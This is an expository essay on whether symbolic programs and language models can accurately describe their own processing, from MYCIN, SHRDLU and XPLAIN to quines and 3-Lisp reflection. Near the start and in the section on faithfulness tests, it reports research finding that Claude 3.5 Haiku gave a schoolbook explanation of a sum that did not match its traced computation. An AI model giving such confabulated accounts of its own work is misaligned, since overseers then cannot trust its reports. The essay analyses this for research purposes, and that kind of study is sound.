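# Whether symbolic systems can give an accurate account of their own internal processing

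## What would count as an accurate account of one's own processing?

A system that produces an answer can often also produce a self-report, a statement about how it reached that answer. A person explains a calculation, a diagnostic program lists the rules it applied, and a chatbot describes its reasoning. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over how far to trust people's self-reports, and computer scientists faced the same question once they built programs that could print explanations of their conclusions. It has since become a practical problem with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce fluent explanations of themselves on request, and their developers have no easy way to check those explanations against the computation.

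Suppose a person, a rule-based program and a language model each add 36 and 59 and get 95. When asked how, each replies that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The replies are identical, but they need not be equally accurate. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, gave this explanation, although tracing the model's internals had revealed a different method.

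### Symbols, rules and networks

In computer science, a symbol is a discrete token that can stand for something and that a system combines and transforms by rules. The standard definition of a machine that works on symbols comes from *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of artificial intelligence research. They called such a machine a physical symbol system. It contains physical patterns, called symbols, which it combines into larger structures, called expressions. It also contains processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions.

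An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process. In a program that adds by the schoolbook method, the character "6" is a symbol and "36" is an expression. The instruction to write down the last digit and carry 1 whenever a column adds up to more than 9 is also an expression, and the system can interpret it.

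One of Newell and Simon's further requirements for a physical symbol system bears directly on self-report. For every process the machine can carry out, there must be an expression that designates it. Having these expressions does not ensure that the system can identify which process it is running.

The two men based the physical symbol system hypothesis on this definition. It holds that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including people, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" means that any such system, if it is large enough, can be organized to show general intelligence. They offered this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. If it is true, human thinking consists of operations on symbols, so a person who describes a train of thought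 in words is at least describing something of roughly the same kind as the words.

A neural network, by contrast, consists of simple units with weighted links between them. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its link and adds up the results, and the total determines the unit's own level of activity. A learning algorithm sets the weights, adjusting them example after example until the outputs are right. Modern networks have millions to trillions of weights, according to Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* In the rule-based program, a programmer can point to the line that carries the 1. A network has no such line, though some group of weights might do equivalent work. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly contrasts language models, which represent information as vectors (lists of numbers),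 with SOAR, an influential symbolic model of human cognition that keeps explicit symbols in a long-term and a short-term memory.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Given "36+59=", the model first converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In the usual design, the transformer, attention layers move information between positions in the text, so information about the 36 and the 59 can reach the position of the equals sign. Other layers, called MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, process the information within each position. The list of numbers at one layer and one position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text, and runs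 the computation again for the next token.

The model generates its explanation of the sum the same way it generated the sum, token by token, as a likely continuation of a text that now includes the question and the answer 95. Attention can also draw on activations from those earlier positions, so information from the original calculation could reach the explanation. It takes an experiment to find out whether any relevant information does.

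### Two senses of "symbolic system"

A symbolic system, in the narrow sense, is one that works by applying rules to symbols. In the wide sense, it is any system that describes itself in symbols or words, however it works internally. A rule-based program that prints an explanation of its own processing is symbolic in both senses. People and language models are symbolic in the wide sense, but researchers disagree about whether they are symbolic in the narrow one.

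The classic argument that the human mind is a symbolic system comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs", as we would expect if the mind recombines symbols, and they held that the neural networks of the 1980s lacked this property. Griffiths and colleagues argue that this kind of evidence is now much weaker, because neural networks now show comparable abilities. In one count they cite, about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared. In their view, logic and grammar still describe the problems that minds solve, but neural networks may better describe how minds solve them. They also concede that these networks learned from language, computer code and mathematics, which are products of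 symbolic systems.

People disagree about whether language models are symbolic partly because they use the word differently. *Understanding Large Language Models* classes them as purely connectionist, meaning networks and nothing else. *Learning and Reasoning with Model-Grounded Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) reinterprets them as symbolic systems whose symbols are natural-language instructions, which comes close to the wide sense of "symbolic". The disagreement is also partly factual, because researchers who examine the insides of networks have found components that resemble symbol processing. Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie between networks that simply implement a traditional symbolic system and networks with nothing symbolic in them.

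Whether a system's processing is symbolic depends on the level at which it is described. Every language model is symbolic in a trivial sense, because it runs on a digital computer that manipulates zeros and ones by fixed rules. But those digits do not individually stand for tens, carrying, or anything else a self-report would mention.

### Why, how and by what means

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard treatment of levels in *Vision* (1982), and his main example is a machine that adds, the supermarket cash register.

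The most abstract level of explanation covers what the cash register computes and why that is the right thing to compute. Marr starts from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions define addition mathematically, so the register should add. The corresponding account of 36 + 59 explains why 95 is correct, for instance because taking 59 away from 95 leaves 36. This account is about numbers, not whoever added them, so it holds equally for the person, the program and the language model, and a system could give it perfectly without knowing anything about itself.

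The next level is the procedure, which covers how the system represents the numbers and what steps it takes with them. Cash registers usually work with decimal numerals, start from the rightmost column and carry when a column exceeds 9. Someone who asks "how did you get that?" normally wants to know the procedure.

The level below that is the mechanism, the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr remarked that a child who adds from right to left may be following the same algorithm as the register, with nerve cells in place of wires and transistors. He also mentioned a working tic-tac-toe computer made of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set. The levels constrain each other only loosely, so one can infer little about the mechanism from the procedure, or vice versa.

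*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. The top level is comparatively well understood, since developers choose the training objective. At the bottom level, researchers can study the units and the circuits they form. The middle level is harder to study because the procedures came from training and no programmer wrote them down. These procedures can be odd. The paper reports that when GPT-4, a model from 2023, was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text. Counting one letter at a time should not produce such a large difference, so if the model had said it counted that way, there would have been good reason to doubt its explanation even before anyone examined its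 internal processing.

Marr's comparison with a bottle of gas at least partly answers the objection that any report in words leaves out nearly everything and so cannot be accurate. Physicists describe the gas by its temperature and pressure, without an equation for each particle, and the description is true so long as it is consistent with what the particles do. Likewise, "I carried the 1" can be a true account of a procedure although it doesn't mention any neurons.

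An accurate account must describe the procedure the system actually used, which depends partly on how the system represents numbers. Marr notes that pocket calculators mostly work in decimal, while general-purpose computers mostly convert to binary. In binary, 36 is 100100 and 59 is 111011. Adding them produces only one carry, out of the leftmost column, and there is no tens column. The schoolbook explanation, in which a 1 is carried into the tens column, can therefore be true of the calculator but is false of the computer, though both display 95. If a programmer wrote a decimal column-by-column routine for the binary machine, the explanation would be true of the program but not of the circuits that run it.

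### True, and caused by what it describes

Suppose a program adds in decimal columns and, after every sum, prints "I added the ones, carried the 1, then added the tens." The sentence is true for 36 + 59 but false for 32 + 41, where there is nothing to carry. It is true of the first sum only by luck, because nothing that happened during the addition influenced what the program printed.

An accurate account of one's own processing must therefore be true of the process at the level it describes, and the process must have caused it, so that a different process would have led to a different report. A self-report that meets both conditions is faithful. A plausible, sincere-sounding report that did not derive from the process it is supposed to describe is a confabulation, even if, like the sentence about 36 + 59, it happens to be true.

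The causal test should require a report to change when the process changes, even if the question and the answer stay the same. It is easy to settle for a weaker test, in which the report only has to vary with the sum. Suppose the programmer changes the extra line so that it looks at the two numbers and mentions a carry only when their last digits add up to more than 9. The line is now correct every time, but someone who saw only the question could have written it. If the programmer then replaced the adding routine with a stored table of answers, the line would still describe carries that no longer took place. Even the stricter test is not sufficient, because a program could log its real steps and then print them with the labels for ones and tens swapped.

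Research on language models has arrived at much the same two tests. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out that conversation alone cannot distinguish introspection from confabulation, so its experiments plant a known state inside a model and check whether the model's self-report reflects it. The criteria listed in a KDnuggets summary with the same title include that the report should be correct and that it should depend causally on the internal state.

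Applying the tests requires some independent knowledge of the process, which is much easier to get for some systems than for others. For a rule-based program, one can read the code and keep a trace, a record of the steps it took in one run. Psychologists mostly have to study people from outside, by changing the circumstances and checking whether people's explanations change to match. Language models fall in between. Their developers can read every number in a model and still not know what they represent because, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains, the models develop their own strategies during training. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it works on an approximate, more readable replacement for the model. When the results of such a method conflict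 with a model's explanation, they are evidence against the explanation, but much weaker evidence than a trace provides for a rule-based program.

### Three doubts

Accurately describing how it worked out one sum would be a modest achievement for a system. There are more general reasons, from different sources, to doubt that a system could describe all of its processing accurately.

One obstacle is logical. If a system is to use a complete description of itself, that description has to be stored inside the system, so it also has to describe itself. Newell and Simon's requirement guarantees a name for every process, but not that the machine can hold a complete and correct description of itself or work out from such a description what it will do next.

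It is also unclear whether the phrase "carried the 1" refers to anything in the language model when the model uses it about its own sum. The model learned the phrase from text that people wrote, largely about sums that people did. On Newell and Simon's definition, an expression designates a thing only if the system can affect that thing or behave in ways that depend on it, and next-token training does not obviously give a model's words that relation to its own activations. Without such a connection, the model's sentence would be about the arithmetic taught in school, even though it is written in the first person.

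The last doubt is whether the processing can be put into words at all. A spoken explanation runs to a few dozen words, while Anthropic says a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes. Temperature is a fair summary of a gas because the motion of the particles has a simple overall pattern. Some processing may have no such pattern. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that networks show some behaviors that "defy easy symbolic description", and philosophers have similarly claimed that a human expert's intuition does not reduce to rules the expert could state.

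## Could the early symbolic programs explain what they did?

By the early 1970s a few programs, written entirely by hand, could answer questions about their own actions. The best known is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It controlled a simulated robot arm that moved toy blocks on a screen, and it took orders and questions in typed English. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding* (Winograd, 1971) includes a sample conversation in which the user orders the robot to stack up two red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. The robot does so, moving a small green pyramid out of the way. Later the user asks why it picked up the pyramid, and SHRDLU answers "to get rid of it". The user keeps asking why, and SHRDLU answers "to clean off the red cube", then "to put it on a large green cube", then that it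 was stacking up the three blocks, and finally "because you asked me to".

To carry out an order, SHRDLU broke it into goals and the goals into smaller goals. To build the stack, it had to put the red cube on the green one, and to do that it first had to clear the red cube by moving the pyramid. The program saved parts of this tree of goals. It answered each "why?" by moving up one level, to the goal that had called for the action, until it reached the user's order. It answered "How did you do it?" by moving down the tree and listing the moves in sequence.

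These answers are faithful at the level of goals. If the robot had moved the pyramid for another purpose, the saved tree would have contained a different goal and SHRDLU would have given a different answer. The user also asked why the robot had dropped a certain block, which it had never done. SHRDLU had no record of dropping anything, so it replied that it could not explain "a non-existent event". A program that only composed plausible reasons could easily have given one.

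SHRDLU could not consult its own code in the same way. Asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it answered "I don't know". The scene contained no example of this, and Winograd comments that there was no easy way to tell without examining the robot's programs. When the user then told it to stack two pyramids, it tried and failed.

### Asking MYCIN why and how

MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. It stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules and gave each conclusion a number for its strength. One rule was that a bacterium is probably *Neisseria*, with a strength of 0.8, if it is round and tests negative on a gram stain, a laboratory dye test.

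MYCIN worked by backward chaining. It started from the question it had to settle and looked for rules whose conclusions would help settle it. It then treated the conditions of those rules as new questions, and it asked the user when it had to. Three invented rules about a sick houseplant are enough to show the method:

- Rule 1: If the leaves are yellow and the soil is soggy, then the plant is overwatered.
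- Rule 2: If the plant is overwatered and the soil smells sour, then the roots are rotting.
- Rule 3: If the roots are rotting, then the treatment is repotting.

The program's goal is to find a treatment. Rule 3 has a conclusion about treatment, so the program must determine whether the roots are rotting. That leads it to Rule 2, whose first condition leads it to Rule 1. No rule determines the color of the leaves, so the program asks the user, who answers that they are yellow. Then it asks whether the soil is soggy.

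Instead of answering, the user types WHY. The program prints that the answer will help determine whether the plant is overwatered. It adds that the leaves are yellow and that, by Rule 1, if the soil is also soggy, the plant is overwatered. A second WHY prints Rule 2 and the goal of finding out whether the roots are rotting. A third prints Rule 3 and the top-level goal, choosing a treatment. The user then confirms the soggy soil and, at the next question, the sour smell. The program recommends repotting.

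HOW traces the reasoning in the opposite direction, from a conclusion back to the facts behind it. If the user asks how the program arrived at repotting, it prints that it used Rule 3 because the roots are rotting. If the user asks how it established that the roots are rotting, it prints Rule 2 with its two conditions. If the user asks how it established the sour smell, it prints "You said so".

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in the hospital. The user asks WHY twice. The first answer gives MYCIN's immediate goal, which is to determine the bacterium's broad category, and the second gives the higher goal of identifying the bacterium. When the user asks HOW about the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the user had answered.

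Randall Davis developed this explanation facility. It relied on a record called the history tree, which MYCIN built during each consultation. For each goal, the tree listed the questions MYCIN had asked, the rules it had tried, whether each rule had succeeded, and why any had failed. So MYCIN could also explain why it had not done something. If a doctor asked whether it had considered steroids, it could name the rule that would have used that information and the condition in that rule that it had already found to be false.

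MYCIN generated its English explanations from its rules. Programmers composed all the rules from about 60 basic functions, and each function had an English template with blanks for the details. MYCIN therefore printed a translation of the same rule that it ran. If a doctor corrected a rule, its explanation changed too.

None of this applied to the interpreter, the part of MYCIN that chose which rules to try and carried them out. Scott and colleagues write that they made no attempt to have MYCIN read the interpreter's code. The programmers wrote routines called specialists, each of which answered one type of question, and built their own understanding of the interpreter into them. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating the specialists, MYCIN could have gone on describing a procedure it no longer followed. Later researchers built programs that inspect their own interpreters.

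### What the rules left out

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975. Within months he wrote an essay on why one short rule was so hard to understand, as he recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993). The rule concerns an antibiotic: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The problem became pressing when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, and found that MYCIN's explanations taught them surprisingly little.

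MYCIN correctly advised against giving tetracycline to children, but if a student asked why, it could print only the rule, because it contained none of the reasoning behind the rule. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, spells out the missing steps. The drug collects in growing bones and permanently discolors the teeth, which is an undesirable change to the body, so the doctor should not give it to a child.

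A doctor who knows the reason for the rule also knows when to break it, such as when the infection might kill the child and blackened teeth are the lesser harm. MYCIN could not make that exception unless somebody wrote another rule.

It is hard to say how much of the argument a program should contain. Each step depends on more detailed ones, and Clancey remarks that the tetracycline explanation soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds. People usually stop asking once an explanation reaches something familiar, but a false explanation can reach something familiar too. Medical students were long taught that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, because the bacteria eat the glucose. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, though it still helps students remember the rule.

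The rules also hid MYCIN's strategy. One rule concludes that certain bacteria may be responsible if the infection is meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence about its cause, the infection is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. These five conditions serve different purposes, although they all look like the same kind of evidence. The age condition keeps the program from asking about a child's drinking. The first three describe the situation in which the rule applies, and their order determines what MYCIN investigates first. The rule's author had a reason for considering meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial, but nobody had put that reason into the program, so MYCIN could not give it to a student who asked.

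Some of the order in which MYCIN asked its questions had no medical reason. When several rules bore on the same goal, MYCIN tried them by number, and the numbers reflected when people had entered them. It asked about alcohol before steroids because a rule about alcoholism, number 535, was entered before one about steroids, number 543. A student watching might take this order for a doctor's judgment about which was more likely to matter.

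Clancey and a colleague, Reed Letsinger, rebuilt the rules as a new program, NEOMYCIN, and wrote its strategy explicitly as separate rules. One of these was to pursue unusual causes if there were any. They kept the medical facts separate and labeled them so that the strategy rules could refer to them. The rebuilding took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the original rules, because much of what they had meant could not be recovered from the rules alone.

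Clancey's criticism covers two different omissions. The first is the fact about teeth, which would help justify what MYCIN did by giving a reason to think it sensible. MYCIN never used that fact in a consultation, so omitting it did not make the program's account of its own processing false. Attaching a sentence about teeth to the tetracycline rule would have added medical information to MYCIN's explanations without describing its processing any better. The second is the order of conditions and rules, which affected what MYCIN did in every consultation, so even a trace of the program's steps is incomplete without it.

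Clancey also later made weaker claims about justifications. In the 1970s, the researchers saw a rule's explanation as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. Clancey wrote in 1993 that they would now call it a design rationale, supplied after the fact. It helps people interpret why someone wrote the rule and improve the rule, but it does not prove the rule correct.

### Keeping the reasons for the program

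In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compared programs like MYCIN to a cook who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Swartout's own example was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. The drug is hard to administer because the helpful dose is close to the poisonous one, and some patients are more sensitive than others.

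An earlier version of the Advisor already produced explanations by translating its code, and traces of its runs, into English. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid disorder, it reported that it had set "the factor of reduction due to myxedema to 0.67", added myxedema to two lists, and removed it from another. All of this was true, but a doctor would find the list bookkeeping mystifying, and the output included no plain statement that the program was going to reduce the dose.

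In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the Advisor and ask him their questions aloud. One asked why it recommended a temporary reduction in digitalis. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program could not have given that answer, because the reason was not in its code.

Swartout's remedy was to have another program, called the Writer, write the Advisor and keep a record of its own decisions. The Writer worked from two collections of knowledge that people had prepared. Storing an English explanation next to each piece of code would have been simpler, but Swartout rejected this because programmers can change the code and forget to update the text, and because they would have to foresee every question.

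One collection, the domain model, held facts about causes and effects. Too little potassium in the blood, too much calcium, and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. The result can be ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The other, the domain principles, held general methods. One was, in effect, to check for any condition that adds to a drug's dangerous effects and lower the dose if it is present.

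The Writer started with the goal of administering digitalis and divided it into more specific goals, one of which was to anticipate poisoning. For that goal, it matched the general method against the facts. It found two conditions that fitted, low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a check for each. It kept dividing goals until it reached basic operations such as multiplication, and it saved the whole tree of goals.

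With this tree, the new Advisor could answer a doctor who asked why it needed the potassium level. It said that it was anticipating digitalis poisoning, described how low potassium and digitalis each affect the heart, and said this was why it would lower the dose. When it next asked for the calcium level and the doctor typed "why?" again, it gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to potassium. The old Advisor, when asked about calcium, had replied only that its goal was to begin therapy, that this involved checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking the one due to calcium.

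XPLAIN's justifications were also caused by what they described. The Advisor checked potassium because the Writer had found potassium in the domain model. If someone deleted that fact and reran the Writer, the check and its explanation would both disappear. But the justification describes how the program was written, so an account of what the Advisor did with a particular patient still requires a trace.

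XPLAIN's justifications could draw only on what people had put into the two collections. If a medical fact in the model was wrong, XPLAIN would accurately report reasoning based on that error. It also did not handle a third kind of question from the 1979 sessions, where users were unsure what the program meant by a term. One student, for example, wondered whether abnormal but steady kidney function counted as "stable". Finally, XPLAIN worked only where someone could first set out the facts and methods of the field, which Swartout did for major portions of a single program.

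### Can only symbolic systems explain themselves?

The computer scientist Walid Saba has argued that explanation of this sort is impossible for neural networks. He makes the case in two essays on the blog of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*: *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy* and *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*. "DNNs" are deep neural networks, the many-layered kind that includes language models. Many of the failures he cites are from models of 2024 or earlier, but his argument about explanation does not depend on those examples.

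Saba holds that explaining a result means running the inference backward, from the output through every step to the original inputs. He says symbolic systems can do this because they keep a "semantic map" of the computation. For example, a symbolic program can store 3 × (5 + 2), an expression from the second essay, as a tree with the multiplication at the top and the addition below it. Afterward it can report that 5 and 2 made 7 and that 3 times 7 made 21. In Saba's account, a neural network breaks its inputs into many small features that mean nothing individually. The original parts are then lost, so nobody can explain the output in terms of them. He also holds that an agent understands addition and multiplication if and only if it can explain them.

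MYCIN's HOW command does much of what Saba describes, and a neural network's ordinary output includes nothing comparable. MYCIN could do this because its programmers had added a history tree, templates and specialists. Without such additions, a symbolic program discards its intermediate results like any other program. For example, a pocket calculator that displays 21 cannot show that it computed 7 along the way.

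Even a complete trace is readable only if the programmers chose readable names. Swartout noted that explanations taken directly from code depend on variable and procedure names that mean something to the user. If somebody renamed "factor of reduction" to "X17" throughout the old Advisor, it would recommend the same doses, but its explanations would no longer make sense to users. The numbers inside a neural network also lack names, although researchers have begun to supply some, as they did when studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. Having names from the start is a large practical advantage for symbolic programs, but it does not support Saba's claim that networks can never be explained.

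The link between understanding and explanation does not hold for MYCIN either. MYCIN applied the tetracycline rule correctly to every child under eight, including kinds of children its programmers had not thought of, but it could not give the reason for it. Either MYCIN did not understand the rule, in which case a symbolic system can generalize without understanding, or it understood the rule and could not explain it.

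An accurate trace can also be useless as an explanation. Suppose a program has to seat twenty guests at two tables so that nobody shares a table with an enemy. It tries every arrangement and finds that none works. Each guest can sit at either table, so the full trace lists 2^20, or 1,048,576, failures. If three of the guests are all enemies of one another, no arrangement could have worked, because two of them must share a table. A host would want to hear that reason, but the program never used it. Printing the reason would correctly justify the program's answer, but the program would be misdescribing its method if it presented the reason as how it found the answer.

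A better program could look for small groups of mutual enemies first, and its short explanation would then describe its processing accurately. So a symbolic program can give an accurate and illuminating account of itself, but only if it solves the problem in a way that people can follow.

Saba wants to keep neural networks and expects them to serve as modules, for instance for recognizing images, in larger systems that reason with symbols. In such a hybrid, the readable trace would begin at the network's output. Suppose a network examined the microscope slide and passed the result "gram-negative" to rules like MYCIN's. A doctor could keep asking HOW and would get a true answer at each rule until she reached the stain. MYCIN's chain also ended there, with "You said so", but the person who had read the slide could at least try to explain the reading. In the hybrid, that explanation would have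 to come from the network.

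## Can a program contain and use a complete description of itself?

MYCIN could translate its rules into English, but it could not read the interpreter that ran them. Every self-explaining program might seem to have to leave something out, because a program that included a copy of all its lines would have to copy the copy too. If the program had 100 lines, adding the copy would make it 200 lines long. It would then need to copy the 100 new lines, and then the lines that copied those, without end.

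A two-line program can produce its own complete text, so this argument is wrong for program text.

### A program that prints itself

The obvious way to write a program that prints its own code fails. In Python, the instruction `print('hello')` prints the word hello. To print the whole instruction, one could quote it inside another `print`, but that makes a longer instruction, which again prints something shorter than itself.

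The solution is to use one piece of text twice. Consider what happens if someone follows this instruction literally:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

The result is the whole instruction again. The quoted part doesn't contain a copy of itself, because the person following the instruction makes the second copy and adds the quotation marks.

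*Recursion Theorem*, a set of course notes from the University of Waterloo, gives a Python program that works in the same way:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name `s`. In the template, `%r` marks a blank, which Python fills with a quoted copy of whatever the program supplies. The code `\n` starts a new line, and `%%` comes out as a single percent sign. The second line fills the blank with the template itself and prints the result. The output begins with `s =`, continues with the template in quotation marks, and ends with a new line that reads `print(s % s)`, so it matches the program character for character. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

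The regress argument applies only to a program that stores its complete description. A quine instead stores a template with a blank in it, and constructs the complete description when it runs.

The mathematician John von Neumann used the same method in the late 1940s, when he worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. His design includes a construction unit, a copying unit, and a coded description of the machinery. The construction unit follows the description to build new machinery. The copying unit then duplicates the description without following it, and the machine attaches the duplicate to the new machinery. The description doesn't need to describe itself, because the machine copies it.

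### Kleene's recursion theorem

In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can do more with its own text than print it. His recursion theorem shows that for any task a program could carry out on the text of a program it was given, such as counting the characters or translating the instructions into English, some program carries out that task on its own text without anyone supplying it.

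*Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) gives the proof in one line. The proof uses an operation that builds an input into a program, much as Python fills the blank in a template. Suppose program p takes two inputs, a and b. Then S(p, a) is the text of a new program that contains a, takes only b as input, and gives the same output as p does on a and b. A program can compute S(p, a) because doing so only requires editing text.

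Let T(p, x) be the result of carrying out the chosen task on the program text p and a further input x. Now write a program e that takes a program text t and an input x, constructs S(t, t), and carries out the task on S(t, t) and x. Finally, build e's own text into e, and call the result z, so that z = S(e, e). Then:

z(x) = e(e, x) = T(S(e, e), x) = T(z, x)

The first equality holds because z is e with e's text built in, the second because of what e does when t is e, and the third because S(e, e) is z. So z carries out the task on its own text. If the task is to print that text, z is a quine.

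Having its own text does not let a program work out everything about its own behavior, because there are questions about programs that no program can answer in every case. A simpler limitation is that a quine's description of itself is accurate only because its author made the template match the rest of the program. If a programmer adds a third line, `print('done')`, to the Python program above and leaves the template alone, the program will still print the old two lines as its text, followed by the word "done".

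A program could instead open the file that contains its code and print the contents. The printout would include any changes made before the run. But if someone edited the file during the run, the program would print the new code while the computer was still running the old code.

### Text and state

A program's text usually stays the same throughout a run, but its state changes at every step. The state includes the current values of the variables, the instruction the program has reached, and the work it still has to do. An adding program has the same text whether it is adding 36 and 59 or 32 and 41, so the text alone doesn't show whether it carried a 1 in a particular run. To report that, the program needs some record of its state.

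The regress returns when a program has to describe its own state as it runs. Suppose a program that adds multi-digit numbers has to log everything it does. It adds 6 and 9 in the ones column and writes a log entry. Writing that entry is also something it did, so it has to write a second entry about the first, then a third about the second, and so on, without ever reaching the tens column.

Memory size also limits self-description. A memory of 1,000 bits can be in 2^1000 different states. If the designer sets aside 400 of those bits for a description of the whole memory, they can hold only 2^400 different descriptions, far too few to give each state its own. A quine avoids this problem because it only has to match one text, which its author chose for the purpose, whereas a description of the state has to be right whatever state the program gets into.

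In practice, programmers stop the regress by accepting a description that is less detailed or slightly out of date. They can let each log entry cover only what happened before the program began to write it. They can also summarize, since the sentence "the program writes one entry after every addition" covers all the logging, however long the run. MYCIN's history tree was also a summary, because it left out the work of building the tree, which doctors would not have wanted to read about. Or the computer can pause the program, copy its memory elsewhere, and examine the copy, which doesn't change during the examination, although the examining program's own state does.

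### Causal connection

Information flows only from a program to its log. If someone altered an entry in MYCIN's history tree after a consultation to list a different rule, MYCIN would explain its advice differently, but the advice would stay the same. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist then at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, gave a general definition of reflection that requires a connection in both directions.

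A computational system contains structures that represent some domain, such as patients or bank accounts. *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (Maes, 1987) calls the system causally connected to its domain if a change in either the structures or the domain changes the other to match. Its example is a program that steers a robot arm and stores the arm's position. If somebody pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves there. A reflective system is one whose domain includes the system itself, with the same two-way connection. By this definition, the system's representation of itself is always accurate, at least for the aspects it represents.

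Maes points out that ordinary software already does a lot of computation about itself, such as keeping performance statistics or deciding which task to pursue next. A reflective language makes such computation easier to write. For example, to make a rule-based program print each rule as it is applied, a programmer using an ordinary rule language has to change the interpreter or rewrite every rule. In a reflective language, she can add a single rule about rules: if a rule has the highest priority, print it along with the data that match its conditions. She can delete the added rule later.

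### Stepping up to the interpreter in 3-Lisp

The classic reflective language is 3-Lisp, which Brian Cantwell Smith designed for his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His dissertation, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (Smith, 1982), requires the language to let a program obtain a full description of its state at any point in a run and resume from that description, even after changing it. The dissertation also requires that the procedures that do the inspecting be open to inspection in the same way.

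3-Lisp is a version of Lisp, a programming language from the 1950s whose programs are nested lists with the operation first. For example, `(+ 10 (* 3 x))` means 10 plus 3 times x. An interpreter reads each expression and carries it out. Since Lisp programs are lists and Lisp is good at processing lists, programmers had long written Lisp interpreters in Lisp itself. Such an interpreter is a description of Lisp in Lisp. However, *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (Smith, 1984) explains that it has no causal connection to the system it models, so a program could read all of it and find nothing about its own current run.

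Smith compares this to someone who capsizes a canoe in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. She needs to know what she was doing when the canoe tipped over; a general description of herself is no help. Her conclusions also have to change the way she paddles.

In 3-Lisp, the description of what the program is doing consists of an expression, an environment and a continuation. Suppose x is 4 and the interpreter has reached the inner part of `(+ 10 (* 3 x))`. The expression is `(* 3 x)`. The environment is the record of what the names currently stand for, including that x is 4. The continuation is what remains to be done with the result, which is to add it to 10 and print the sum.

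An ordinary Lisp program cannot access its environment or continuation. 3-Lisp provides access to both through reflective procedures. The interpreter processes an ordinary procedure's code as part of the user's program, but it runs a reflective procedure as though it were part of the interpreter, and passes it the expression, the environment and the continuation. A single line of the 34-line interpreter implements this.

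Suppose a programmer writes a reflective procedure called `inspect` and changes the program to `(+ 10 (inspect (* 3 x)))`. The procedure receives `(* 3 x)` before the interpreter has calculated it, along with the environment and the continuation. If it prints what it receives and hands everything back unchanged, the program prints 22. If it hands back an environment in which x is 5, the program prints 25. It can also skip the multiplication and pass the number 3 straight to the continuation, which adds 10 and prints 13.

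One of Smith's examples shows why a programmer might want this. A program has to divide 4 by x − 1, multiply the result by 3 and add 2, but if x is 1 it would be dividing by zero. Before the division and multiplication start, a reflective procedure saves the continuation, which at that point is to add 2. If x turns out to be 1, another reflective procedure discards the current continuation, which includes the division and multiplication, and passes the number 15 to the saved one, giving 17. Many languages have a built-in command for this kind of escape, but in 3-Lisp users can define it in a few lines.

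`inspect`'s reports can pass the causal test for a faithful report. The code of `inspect` stays the same, but it reports that x is 4 in one run and 5 in another, and it finds a different continuation if the programmer changes the addition to a subtraction. MYCIN's explanation routines could stop matching its interpreter. Maes notes that languages like 3-Lisp avoid this problem because they use the same representation to run the program and to reason about it.

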